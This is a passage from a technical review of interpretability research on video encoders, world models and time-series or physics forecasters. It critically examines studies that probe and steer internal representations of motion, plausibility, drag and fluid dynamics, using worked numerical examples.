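A neuron with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2 responds most strongly to motion at 90° and most weakly to motion at 270°. At layer 8, the neurons' preferred directions covered the whole circle, and the pattern of activity across them formed a ring. At layer 0, the preferred directions were disorganised. Speed did not form a ring at any depth.

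Moving an activation around the plane containing the ring had little effect on the direction. The researchers then estimated how many dimensions hold direction by training a probe, removing the dimensions it used, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating until the probes failed. Direction took about 40 to 50 dimensions in the zone and up to 80 near the output, and plausibility took about 20. The counts depend on the stopping rule and other details of the procedure. Another analysis in the preprint gives 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8.

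They then steered along these dimensions in V-JEPA 2-L. They split each activation at layer 8 into a part inside the direction subspace and a remainder, replaced the first part with values that make all the probes predict a chosen angle, and added the remainder back. When they steered along only one probe's dimensions, the error relative to the target angle stayed above 80°, about the same as with no steering. It fell below 0.5° when they used the dimensions from all the probes.

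For example, suppose the model holds 20 copies of a direction, each as its own cosine and sine, and a new probe reads their average. The ball moves at 0°, so every copy is (1, 0), and the target is 90°, or (0, 1). Changing one copy gives an average of (0.95, 0.05), which the probe reads as 3°. Changing ten gives 45°, and only changing all 20 gives 90°.

The figure of 0.5° probably makes the method look better than it is, because the procedure chooses the new activation to satisfy the steering probes. The preprint also reports a fairer test, which applies a separate probe, trained on different clips, to the steered activations. Without steering, this probe's predictions were on average 82.9° from the target. Steering with the dimensions of up to five probes left the error above 50°, and using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. The separate probe was off by 4.9° on unaltered clips, so the steering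 worked well but not perfectly.

Even this test doesn't show whether the model uses the new direction. A video encoder outputs vectors, not answers or movements, and the researchers measured the effect with a probe on the same layer they had edited. The result therefore describes how the information is arranged at layer 8. Later layers might ignore some of the 40 dimensions, or respond to a few much more than the rest. Steering a language model changes what it writes, so the ICML abstract's claim that direction needs "orders of magnitude" more dimensions than steering in language models compares two different kinds of effect. Steering a language model can also take more than one dimension, as when changing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku took six.

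One way around this is to connect the encoder to a component that uses its output to predict or act. V-JEPA's training already uses a predictor, which fills in the representation of hidden parts of a clip. If steering at layer 8 turned the ball's path in the predictor's output, that would be much better evidence that the model uses the edited dimensions. Alrasheed and colleagues attached the same predictor and planner to several frozen encoders and tested them on a simulated manipulation task. They nearly always succeeded with both V-JEPA models, but failed most of the time with the other encoders. The study did not edit any directions, but a similar set-up could be used to measure how an edit changes performance on the task.

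### Direction before the zone

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* (ICML 2026 workshop) seems to contradict the finding that direction appears late. It also used V-JEPA 2-L, with 400 synthetic clips in eight directions. A probe identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7, before the transition that Joseph and colleagues located between layers 7 and 8.

Much of the difference probably comes from the measurements. Choosing among eight directions 45° apart is easier than estimating an angle. A probe on the whole clip can also combine scattered clues, as the pooled probes did in the earlier study. That study trained 15 successive probes on direction at layer 0 before they failed, so layer 0 already contained some information about direction. Starting positions may also have helped, if the workshop clips did not vary them enough. Running both kinds of probe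 on the same clips, with starting positions balanced across directions, would show how much each factor contributes.

The remaining disagreement is over wording. The ICML abstract's claim that direction "emerges only" in the zone holds for single patches. If the claim means that no linear probe can find direction earlier, the workshop result contradicts it.

The workshop study reports that direction occupies 57% of the latent dimensions, or about 584 of 1,024, while repeated probing found 40 to 50. Both estimates can be correct if, as seems likely, the 57% counts the coordinates that a probe uses. For example, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) uses all four coordinates but spans only one dimension.

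The workshop study also removed the direction subspace at layer 7, which had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. This is good evidence that the subspace is special, but the ratio doesn't show how much was lost. If removing random directions changed a score by 0.1 points, removing the subspace would change it by only 4.3. On real clips from Kinetics the ratio was 5.3, so the subspace was less distinctive in ordinary video.

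### Camera motion, anomalies and intuitive physics

In real video, patches also change because the camera moves. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for camera motion, anomalies and intuitive physics. It reports ROC AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, as a percentage, so 50 is chance. Probes scored above 90 for camera motion, with the best results 60–70% of the way through the network, and above 60 for anomalies. A layer that is good for reading a ball's direction may therefore be too early for reading camera motion.

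They also found that a video's activations follow a smooth curve over time. To interpolate camera motion, they steered along a spline, a smooth curve through chosen points, and the progression was more coherent than along a straight line. The spline probably keeps the activations closer to states the model produces without steering.

Both models were near chance on intuitive physics, which is hard to reconcile with the 85–95% on IntPhys, especially as Joseph is also a co-author of this study. The most likely causes are the test videos and the probes. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) show how much both can affect results in *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* They used a newer benchmark, IntPhys 2, which groups two possible and two impossible clips of each scene. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible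 ones, which happens by chance one time in six. The best model, V-JEPA 2.1, got 66.67% of scenes right.

This result came from an attentive probe, a small transformer that receives the vectors for all positions and can compare them over time. Such a probe recovers more information than a linear probe on pooled activations, but it may compute some of the physics itself instead of reading it from the encoder. Punzo and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on clips with shuffled frames and on clips that repeated a single frame. Shuffling lowered performance considerably, with the largest drop on a second benchmark of paired real and simulated videos, so the probes depended on the order of events.

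They found physics easiest to read at middle to late depths, compared with about a third of the way up in the earlier study. But they probed only four depths, at roughly 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each network. The first is before the expected transition and the second is well after it, so their data can't confirm or rule out a jump at one third.

### Steering plausibility with one vector

A single vector that changed which scenes a model represents as physically possible would be very useful, because controlling dozens of dimensions is awkward. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports such a vector in VideoMAE-base, a small 12-layer model. Alam trained a linear probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys scenes, normalized its weight vector w to get v = w/‖w‖, and steered with v at every patch, with strength α.

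The probe classified every test video as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered directly.

Adding the vector at the layer the probe reads guarantees this result arithmetically. Before σ, the probe's score is w·h + b. Adding αv raises it by α‖w‖, regardless of what the video shows or what the model computes. If w = (3, 4), its length is 5, so α = 5 adds 25 to the score. A video with a score of −1, or a 27% probability of being impossible, moves to 24, or nearly 100%. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels would respond in the same way.

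Alam also added the vector at each of the 12 layers in turn. Adding it at any of layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's classification, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 had no effect. The probe reads layer 5, so changes at later layers can't affect it. If the probe had been at layer 9, the cut-off would have been there instead. The cut-off therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physics representation sits at layer 5 and below. The results for layers 0 to 4 do show that part of the added vector persists to layer 5, as expected in a residual stream.

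The evidence for a physics zone in this model is also weak. The probe was right 70.1% of the time at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, a difference well within the variation between test splits. Alam found that two or three dimensions account for plausibility, compared with about 20 in the larger encoders. But the repeated probing used to count dimensions stops when accuracy approaches chance, so the count will nearly always be small when accuracy starts at only 70%.

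Alam also reports an angle of 90.0° between the plausibility vector and a vector for left or right motion, and presents it as stronger separation than the 69–83° in the larger encoders. But the 69–83° figures are angles between whole subspaces, which would be smaller even if the subspaces were unrelated. Two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions nearly always lie within a few degrees of a right angle.

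Measuring the effect with a separately trained probe at layer 11 would test this method better. Alam suggests using the decoder from VideoMAE's training to turn steered activations back into video. If objects in that video passed through one another, it would show that the vector changes more than a probe's score.

### Physics engines and distributed codes

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how people predict the motion of objects. Some think the mind works somewhat like a video game's physics engine, storing a few variables such as position and velocity and using them for every task. Others think people rely on separate, more specialised computations. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 are closer to the second description, because the models encode direction of motion in dozens of dimensions, and these overlap with the dimensions that encode physical plausibility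 no more than expected by chance.

The number of dimensions is weak evidence for this. In the example with 20 copies, direction occupies 40 dimensions, but the model stores only one variable, and setting all the copies together changes it cleanly. In a real model, the copies might belong to different patches or moments, and a model that works on patches would probably store even a simple velocity this way. A physics engine could also store its variables in mixed or curved coordinates and predict just as well. The workshop study reaches the opposite conclusion from similar findings and calls direction a "causally functional latent variable", so the dispute is partly about how compact a representation must be to count as a variable.

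Training probably matters too. Joseph and colleagues cite a transformer, trained on physics simulations, that can be steered with a few directions, and they limit their own conclusion to video encoders trained by hiding parts of the input. The balls in their data also never collide, so the study can't show how an encoder handles forces or contact.

Showing that a video encoder reuses one representation of motion for several tasks would be better evidence of an internal physics engine than measuring the representation's size. In a physics engine, changing a ball's stored velocity changes its next position, whether it will hit the wall, and whether its path looks plausible. A researcher could steer the encoder's representation of a ball's direction halfway through a clip and check whether probes for all three change consistently in later layers. If only the direction probe responds, the model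 keeps separate representations for separate tasks.

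## Editing a world model's state and predicting forward from it

Unlike a video encoder such as V-JEPA 2, a world model has a transition function that can predict future states from an edited one. A researcher can therefore change a ball's stored velocity, run the model forward twelve steps, and check whether the ball ends up where the new velocity would take it.

### Rollouts, replays and surprise

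In a rollout, the model continues from its own predictions, using actions that the researcher takes from a recording or invents. If the model has a decoder, the decoder turns each predicted state into a picture. Otherwise the researcher must use probes, which may be less accurate on predicted states than on the observed states they were trained on.

A replay repeats a trajectory with one part of the state changed. For example, the earlier model stores a ball's position p and velocity v as z₁ = p + v and z₂ = p − v. Adding (1, −1) to the state (4, 2) raises the velocity from 1 to 2 and leaves the position at 3. The model then applies its own rule to the original and edited states to predict a future from each.

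| Step | Original state | Original position | Edited state | Edited position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | 3 | (5, 1) | 3 |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 4 | (7, 3) | 5 |
| 2 | (6, 4) | 5 | (9, 5) | 7 |
| 3 | (7, 5) | 6 | (11, 7) | 9 |

The gap between the two positions grows by 1 at each step, as it should after a change in velocity. If the edit had changed the position by mistake, the gap would have been constant from the start. Both runs must use the same actions and, if the model samples its codes at random, the same random draws.

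Surprise measures how far an observation departs from the model's forecast. Dreamer and similar models assign probabilities to the possible codes for the next observation before it arrives (the prior, p) and again afterwards (the posterior, q). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two:

surprise = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose a ball is behind a screen and the model gives equal probability to the ball coming out on the left or the right, so the prior is (0.5, 0.5). The next frame shows what is probably the ball's edge on the left, and the posterior is (0.9, 0.1). The surprise is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the frame had left the probabilities unchanged, the surprise would be zero. Swapping the prior and posterior gives 0.511, so the order matters. A strange frame can also score zero if the encoder doesn't represent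 what is strange about it.

### How long a recurrent state keeps information

David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced a method in 2013 for finding out what a recurrent network can remember. It has four steps:

1. Hold the input constant, so that the network becomes one function, s′ = F(s).
2. Search for fixed points, states that the function leaves unchanged, by minimising ½‖F(s) − s‖² from many starting states.
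3. At each fixed point, calculate the Jacobian J, which shows how a small change in s alters the next state.
4. Find the eigenvalues of J. Along the direction that belongs to an eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies a small deviation by λ.

After n steps, the deviation is λⁿ times its original size. With λ = 0.9, about 35% of a memory stored along that direction is left after ten steps, compared with about 90% with λ = 0.99. An eigenvalue above 1 pushes the state further from the fixed point. In a network that Sussillo and Barak trained to remember three on/off switches, each of the eight combinations had its own stable fixed point.

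In the example of the automated car, suppose the world model updates ten times a second and stores the position of a hidden pedestrian along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9. After the pedestrian has been behind the van for one second, about two thirds of this information would be gone. An engineer could find this weakness without staging the scene. But the calculation holds only near the fixed point and for the chosen input, so the engineer would need to repeat it for other views of the road.

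### Probing and shifting two game simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the games' memory and trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to predict them, using 10,000 frames per game. The table shows R² for Breakout at the best layer.

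| Quantity | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The linear probes come close to the nonlinear ones, with a gap of at most 0.03 in Pong. Only the results for the ball are very informative about the models, since a probe on raw pixels recovers the paddle and the score just as well. Even for the ball, the part of IRIS that encodes single frames accounts for most of the result. A probe on that encoder reached 0.83 for the horizontal position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles change over time instead, but probes for single-frame quantities can't confirm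 this.

The choice of layer also matters a lot in DIAMOND. At one decoder stage, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91. A researcher who ran only the linear probe there would have concluded that the stage didn't encode this position.

To test whether IRIS uses these directions, Zhang shifted its layer 5 activations in Breakout along the probes' weight vectors and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. The predictions changed more as the shift grew, with correlations of at least 0.96. At the largest reported shift, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball.

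Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the representations, but the evidence is weak. A larger shift in almost any direction will change the predictions more, so the comparison needs shifts of the same length in random directions. The divergence also doesn't show how the predictions changed. Decoding the predicted frame and checking whether the ball had moved to the right would be a much better test.

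### Plans in a recurrent Sokoban agent

An edit to an agent is easier to judge because the agent acts on it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some pushes can't be undone, so planning helps. The agent learned from reward alone, without a separate world model.

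Linear probes on the agent's recurrent state could predict, for each square of the board, from which side the agent would later step onto that square and in which direction it would push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a plan that covers many future moves. Bush and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the state at chosen squares to encode a different route, which influenced the agent's moves.

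This is stronger evidence than the IRIS experiment because the researchers specified the new behaviour in advance. The plans also appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving, as one would expect of a network that plans.

### Reading, surprising and editing LeWorldModel

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model, LeWM, that compresses each frame into a vector of 192 numbers. Its training loss has two terms. The first penalizes errors in predicting the next frame's vector, and the second spreads the vectors out so that the model can't predict perfectly by giving every frame the same vector.

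In the Push-T task, a small round arm pushes a T-shaped block. Linear probes on the model's state reached a correlation of 0.974 for the arm's position, 0.986 for the block's position and 0.902 for the block's angle. Nonlinear probes raised all three to at least 0.990. A decoder trained afterwards could redraw the scene from the state's 192 numbers. In rollouts of a 3D task, the decoded pictures kept the general layout but lost details such as the angle of the gripper.

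LeWM predicts a single vector and gives no probabilities, so Maes and colleagues measured surprise as the difference between the predicted and the actual future. They changed recorded trajectories in three environments by either suddenly moving objects to random places or changing an object's colour. Surprise rose significantly after the moves in all three, but not after the colour changes.

The paper concludes that the model is more sensitive to physical violations than to visual ones, but there may be a simpler explanation. A model that always predicted "no change" would also make a large error when an object jumps across the scene. And if colours never change during training, remembering them hardly helps prediction, so the vector may contain little about colour. A harder test would use impossible events without a jump, such as a block that keeps sliding when it should have stopped.

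The orikabeli blog post *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model* reports an informal attempt to edit LeWM's encoder on Push-T. Small networks trained to read positions from the encoder's output measured each edit's effect. Steering along a linear probe's direction moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels, according to these readings. Patching from another frame also moved the arm, but only when the block had the same angle in both frames. No method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much.

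SAE features also failed, although the SAEs on image patches explained 97–99% of the variance. Of the five features most useful for predicting the block's vertical position, only two tracked it more closely than they tracked anything else. orikabeli attributes the failure to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to separate the block from the arm.

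The explanation is plausible but untested. Probes can read the positions of the arm and the block separately, so the encoder distinguishes them to some extent. One could take the block's direction, remove the part that also changes the arm's reading, and steer with the rest. Training on frames with independently placed arms and blocks would test the explanation directly. The experiment used only ten frames, and because it left out the predictor, it can't show whether the edited arm would then push the block correctly.

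### One edit followed by twelve unaided steps

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examines how editing a world model's state affects its later predictions. The model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide, using noisy measurements of the discs rather than images. Liu and Chen wanted to change one component of one disc's velocity with a single edit, then let the model run for twelve steps without further observations or corrections.

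They first checked that the model could predict the changed future when it received the new velocity as an ordinary observation. Without this check, a failed edit could simply mean that the model can't predict such a future. They then constructed the edit in three steps:

1. For 1,024 pairs of trajectories that differ only in one velocity component, subtract the original state from the changed state.
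2. Find the r directions that capture most of these differences, and place them in a matrix U.
3. Fit a linear map plus a constant that takes the discs' true state and the requested change, and returns the amounts c to add along the r directions.

The edit is then s* = s + U·c, which does not require the state the model would have reached after observing the change.

Four directions worked, but one or two were not enough. Liu and Chen then held the procedure fixed and applied it to three newly trained models, using new directions for each. Two models passed all the tests. The third passed on trajectories with a collision but missed the criteria too often on trajectories without one. Random edits of the same length, and edits meant for the other disc, did not produce the requested future.

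The edit could also change both velocity components of a disc at once, although the directions and the map came only from changes to one component at a time. These double edits met the criteria in 90% of test cases, compared with 96–97% when the model observed the change.

In a linear approximation of the model's dynamics, Liu and Chen found that only about 2% of the edit's effect remained within the four directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the state. The four directions are therefore a convenient place to insert a change, but the model does not store the scene in them alone. Two discs have four velocity components between them, which may be why four directions were enough, though Liu and Chen tested no number between two and four.

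Position edits failed. The intended edit passed the basic accuracy test, but so did a random edit and no edit at all, probably because the shifts were too small for the test to detect. If Liu and Chen had reported only the intended edit, the result would have looked like a success.

The main limitation is that the model's training data included trajectories with sudden velocity changes, which are rare in the data used to train ordinary world models. This kind of edit may work less well on a model trained only on undisturbed motion.

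### Drag that a linear probe misses

A model can represent a quantity even when a probe fails to find it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In the paper's simulation, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, stiffness and drag (how quickly it slows down) differ between episodes but can't be seen in any single frame.

The main model receives images, touch and the finger's movement, and predicts all three. On short windows with a lot of contact, a linear probe on its state predicted drag with an R² of 0.12. A small recurrent network trained directly on the same inputs reached 0.41, so the inputs contained more information about drag than the probe found in the model's state.

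Tan and colleagues then tested whether the model's forecasts depend on drag. They released moving objects, let the model predict how far each would glide in 16 steps, and measured how the distance changed with drag. They compared this slope with the simulator's:

S = slope in the forecasts / slope in the simulator

S is 1 if the forecasts depend on drag correctly and 0 if drag makes no difference to them. S was 1.04, so the predicted distances fell with drag at almost exactly the right rate, although they were somewhat too short overall.

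For example, suppose a model stores an object's velocity, v, and the change in that velocity per step, c. Drag is the fraction of its speed that the object loses at each step, or −c/v.

| Velocity v | Change c | Drag | Next velocity v + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The forecast v + c is correct in every row, and it depends on drag. But a linear probe can only add multiples of v and c to a constant, and the two directions of motion cancel out, so its best prediction is 0.2 in every row and R² is 0. A nonlinear probe could divide c by v and recover drag exactly. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a quantity isn't stored linearly, and a model can use a quantity without computing it as a separate number.

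Tan and colleagues' result is less clear-cut than this example because the 0.12 and the 1.04 come from different situations. The 0.12 is probably low largely because drag has little effect while the finger is pushing. On glides, the linear probe recovered drag far better, though still much less well than the recurrent network did from the inputs. A low probe score in one situation is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do in another.

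A probe can also recover a property accurately when the model predicts that property's effects wrongly. The researchers trained a second model with extra targets designed to make the three properties easy to read. A linear probe then recovered drag on glides almost perfectly, yet the predicted glides became longer as drag increased, when they should have become shorter. For mass, the extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect of a push hardly changed (0.68 before and 0.72 after).

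Much of that error came from how the researchers had trained the model's output stage. They froze the rest of the second model and trained a new output stage, which had an error of 0.34 when trained to predict future states and 0.19 when trained directly on the difference that a push makes. The state therefore contained information that the output stage did not learn to use from the usual training.

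What a probe can read from a model's state also depends on what the model is trained to predict. A probe could not read stiffness from a model that received touch as an input but did not have to predict it (R² of −0.01). Training the model to predict touch raised the R² to between 0.43 and 0.50. On recordings from a real robot, a probe on an untrained network read the current force with an R² of 0.91, because the force was among the inputs. The R² fell to −0.16 after training to predict only images, but was 0.88 when the network was trained to predict force as well. Someone who wants to monitor a robot's contact force should therefore train the world model to predict it.

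### Good control with poor predictions

If a model controls its environment well, one might expect its predictions to be accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three simple control tasks with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. They call a model faithful if its state preserves everything about the environment and if predicting in the model's coordinates gives the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding it:

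f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here f is the true dynamics, f̂ is the model's dynamics, and r is the map from true states to the model's states, as in the discussion of identifiability. They measure the second condition by rolling the model out for H steps and calculating R² between the predicted states and those encoded from the real observations. They call this latent rollout consistency. The table shows results for CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Velocity error is given as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets.

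| Model and input | Consistency after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3, pixels | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3, pixels and true velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2, pixels | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2, pixels and true velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM, pixels | 96.7% | 10.2% |
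| LeWM, pixels and true velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks from pixels despite poor consistency. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that their controllers, which learn from reward, may compensate for prediction errors. LeWM had high consistency over these ten steps but earned a reward of only 151 from pixels, compared with 757 from true states. The ten steps last 0.2 seconds, and swinging up a pole takes much longer.

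Part of the gap may come from the test data. The evaluation used random actions, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned mostly from the behaviour of their own controllers. The models may predict better in the situations that these controllers produce.

Missing velocity explains some of the difficulty with pixels, since supplying it greatly improved TD-MPC2's predictions. It made DreamerV3's worse, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to the model. The coordinates used to represent the state also matter. The researchers gave LeWM the complete true state after passing it through invertible nonlinear layers, which preserved all the information but in coordinates that were harder to learn from. LeWM still solved CartPole with one layer but failed with two.

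Probes alone can't detect bad predictions, as another experiment shows. Researchers encoded CartPole's state perfectly and added noise only to the transitions. Probes on the encoded states kept an R² of 1 however much noise they added, while the reward fell. Because these probes test only how well the model represents the current state, anyone relying on its forecasts also needs to test its rollouts.

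### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train models whose dynamics are simple enough to read. world2vec, the model by Schmidt and colleagues whose separate training runs agreed closely, predicts how fast its state changes and takes small steps:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt · f̂(zₜ, aₜ)

Training compares whole rollouts of 10 to 40 steps with the encoded observations, so it penalizes small errors that build up over time. Consistency after one second averaged 96–98% across three control tasks, compared with 37–51% for similar models trained on single steps. The model also earned high rewards on two of the tasks.

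A model with high consistency predicts its own coordinates well, but those coordinates can still leave out much of the physical situation. In one version of world2vec, lengthening the training rollouts from 1 to 20 steps raised consistency on CartPole from 0% to 86%, yet a nonlinear probe recovered only 38% of the variance in the true state both before and after the change. CartPole from pixels was also the task that world2vec didn't solve.

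In these control experiments, f̂ was an ordinary neural network, which is no easier to read than any other. For a readable version, Schmidt and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum of simple terms:

f̂(z) = Ξ·θ(z)

Here θ(z) lists products of the coordinates, such as z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂, and Ξ holds their weights. A penalty pushes most weights to zero. For a weight on a spring, the result might be

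rate of change of z₁ = z₂
rate of change of z₂ = −4z₁ − 0.2z₂

A person can see from these lines that z₂ is the velocity, the spring pulls back with a strength of 4, and friction has a strength of 0.2.

They tested this version on 71 simulated chaotic systems, with the variables scrambled into 50 numbers. It predicted about as well as a neural network. They print the recovered equations beside the true ones for a system called SprottA, which they chose from the ten systems with the best predictions. To write the equations in the original variables, they used the true states to undo the remaining linear mixing.

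This last step would be impossible with an unknown system. The equations would still be short enough to read, but their variables might be mixtures, as in the rule z₁′ = 1.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ for the rolling ball. It is still unknown whether the method gives readable equations for a scene filmed by a camera.

*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) changes the state instead of the dynamics. It is a variant of LeWM in which many of the state's numbers are exactly zero and the rest are positive. The idea comes from an extreme case in which a corridor is divided into ten cells and a position is represented by ten numbers, with a 1 for the occupied cell and 0s elsewhere. The action "move one cell right" then only shifts the 1, which a fixed matrix can do, even if the motion would be complicated in other coordinates. But four variables with ten cells each would need 10,000 numbers. LpWM avoids this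 by letting many numbers be nonzero at once.

On Push-T, sparse states raised the planning success rate by 24 to 57 percentage points with one fairly simple predictor and by 11 to 23 points with a linear predictor that used three past states. Sparse and ordinary states did about equally well with large transformer predictors, and both failed with the simplest linear predictor. Sparse states thus make the dynamics easier for a small predictor to learn, and perhaps easier for a researcher to analyse.

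Kuang and colleagues also report that the state splits into two readable parts. They trained the model on a scene whose zones have different dynamics. The set of active numbers identified the zone as accurately as the full state did, while the sizes of those numbers were better for reading the position within the zone. The set also changed at the borders when the image didn't show the zones, so the model must have learned them from how things moved.

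This split did not carry over by itself to a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The researchers hoped that the set of active numbers would change when the gripper touched the cube, but at first the changes followed the arm's own motion (a correlation of 0.87) and had almost nothing to do with contact (0.05). They then added a training term that favours keeping the same numbers active from one frame to the next, which built in their own expectation about how often the state should change. The correlation with motion fell to 0.40 and the correlation with contact rose to 0.61, which made the state more readable without affecting planning.

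## Steering simulators, forecasters and robot policies

Some large models forecast the weather, continue a fluid simulation or move a robot arm, so their outputs come in physical units. A researcher who steers such a model can measure the effect without a probe, for example as a change in wind speed or a distance in millimetres.

### Steering vectors from two sets of runs

A steering vector v is usually the average activation on inputs with a property minus the average on inputs without it, so whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. The researcher then adds αv to new activations, where α sets the strength.

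Suppose an activation has one coordinate for a time series' trend and another for its average level. The mean activation is (3, 2) for rising series and (1, 1) for flat ones, so the difference v is (2, 1). Adding v to a flat series' activation of (1, 1) gives (3, 2), which is typical of a rising series. It also raises the level, because the rising series in the sample happened to have higher values, so the whole forecast may be too high. If v is first multiplied by a strength α = 0.05, the change may be too small to have any effect. With α = 5, the activation becomes (11, 6), which may be far from anything a real series produces. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths and check properties of the output that they didn't intend to change.

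Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, used this method on MOMENT and Chronos, two families of transformers trained on large collections of time series. They generated straight lines and sine waves from formulas so that they could control slope and period exactly. Their vector was the difference between the two sets' medians, which are less sensitive to a few unusual series than averages are. They report that the vector could steer forecasts towards a chosen pattern, such as an upward trend, and that changing many positions worked better than changing one.

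They added a vector at every layer, which makes the strength α harder to interpret. Suppose the difference between the two sets is 1 after the first layer and grows to 2 after the second. Adding 1 after the first layer should then produce a difference of 2 after the second. Adding the second layer's vector, which is also 2, brings the difference to 4, twice the intended change. Setting α = 1 at every layer is therefore a much stronger intervention than setting α = 1 at a single layer.

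### Removing features from a forecaster

Removing SAE features can also show which parts of a forecaster's state affect its predictions. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained SAEs at six places in the large version of Chronos-T5, which converts each value in a time series into one of 4,096 discrete codes. Mishra removed features one at a time and measured the CRPS, an error score for forecasts that give a range of possible outcomes. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as evidence that every tested feature matters.

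In the largest test, removing any one of 200 features from the final encoder layer raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet when Mishra removed the 200 features cumulatively, the error only went from 3.59 to 3.58. The single-feature tests compare the altered run with the original model, so most of the 2.37 probably comes from replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect copy rather than from removing the feature. A better baseline would be a run with the copy inserted and no features removed.

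The evidence is stronger halfway through the encoder, where removing a single feature raised the error by as much as 38.61. Removing 64 features there raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32, so the forecast depends on at least some of them.

It is less certain what these features represent. Mishra labelled features by how well they correlated with properties of synthetic series, and labelled 1,024 of this layer's 8,192 features "upward level shift" but fewer than ten "downward level shift". A layer that detects sudden changes should presumably detect drops too, so many of the "upward" features may respond to something else, such as high values. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns, but the labels are too uncertain to support this, and Mishra tested the removals on only one benchmark.

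Probes on forecasters also need controls. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tests probes for rare events on six pretrained forecasters, and compares them with the same probes on randomised versions of the models and with a simple baseline that needs no training.

### Adding vortices to a simulated fluid

Walrus is a transformer trained on simulations of fluids and materials to predict how a system will develop from its recent states. *Physics Steering* (Fear and colleagues, 2025) built steering vectors for it by subtracting its activations in one physical regime, such as a smooth flow, from those in another, such as a flow with vortices. Adding the difference during a prediction produced vortices in a flow that would otherwise have stayed smooth, and subtracting it suppressed them.

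The vectors also affected simulations of other kinds of system that weren't used to make them. This suggests that Walrus represents some physical features similarly across systems. A vector could also affect other systems for a cruder reason, such as adding a similar pattern of velocities everywhere, so it helps to check whether the steered output still obeys the relevant physical laws.

A single difference was enough to steer Walrus, whereas setting the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 took dozens of dimensions. But the two experiments measured different things. Researchers looked for any change in the flow Walrus predicted, while the V-JEPA 2 researchers tried to set the motion to an exact angle, whatever its original direction, and measured the result with a probe.

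How the vector is made may also explain part of the gap. In the earlier example, a model stores 20 copies of a ball's direction, and changing one copy has little effect. Subtracting the average activation for balls moving at 0° from the average for balls moving at 90° gives a vector that changes every copy by (−1, 1). This vector is a single direction in activation space, although the copies occupy 40 dimensions. Adding it makes a ball move at 90° only if the ball starts at 0°. A ball moving at 180° has copies of (−1, 0), which become (−2, 1), or 153°. One vector can therefore be enough to make a particular change, but not to set any angle from any starting direction.

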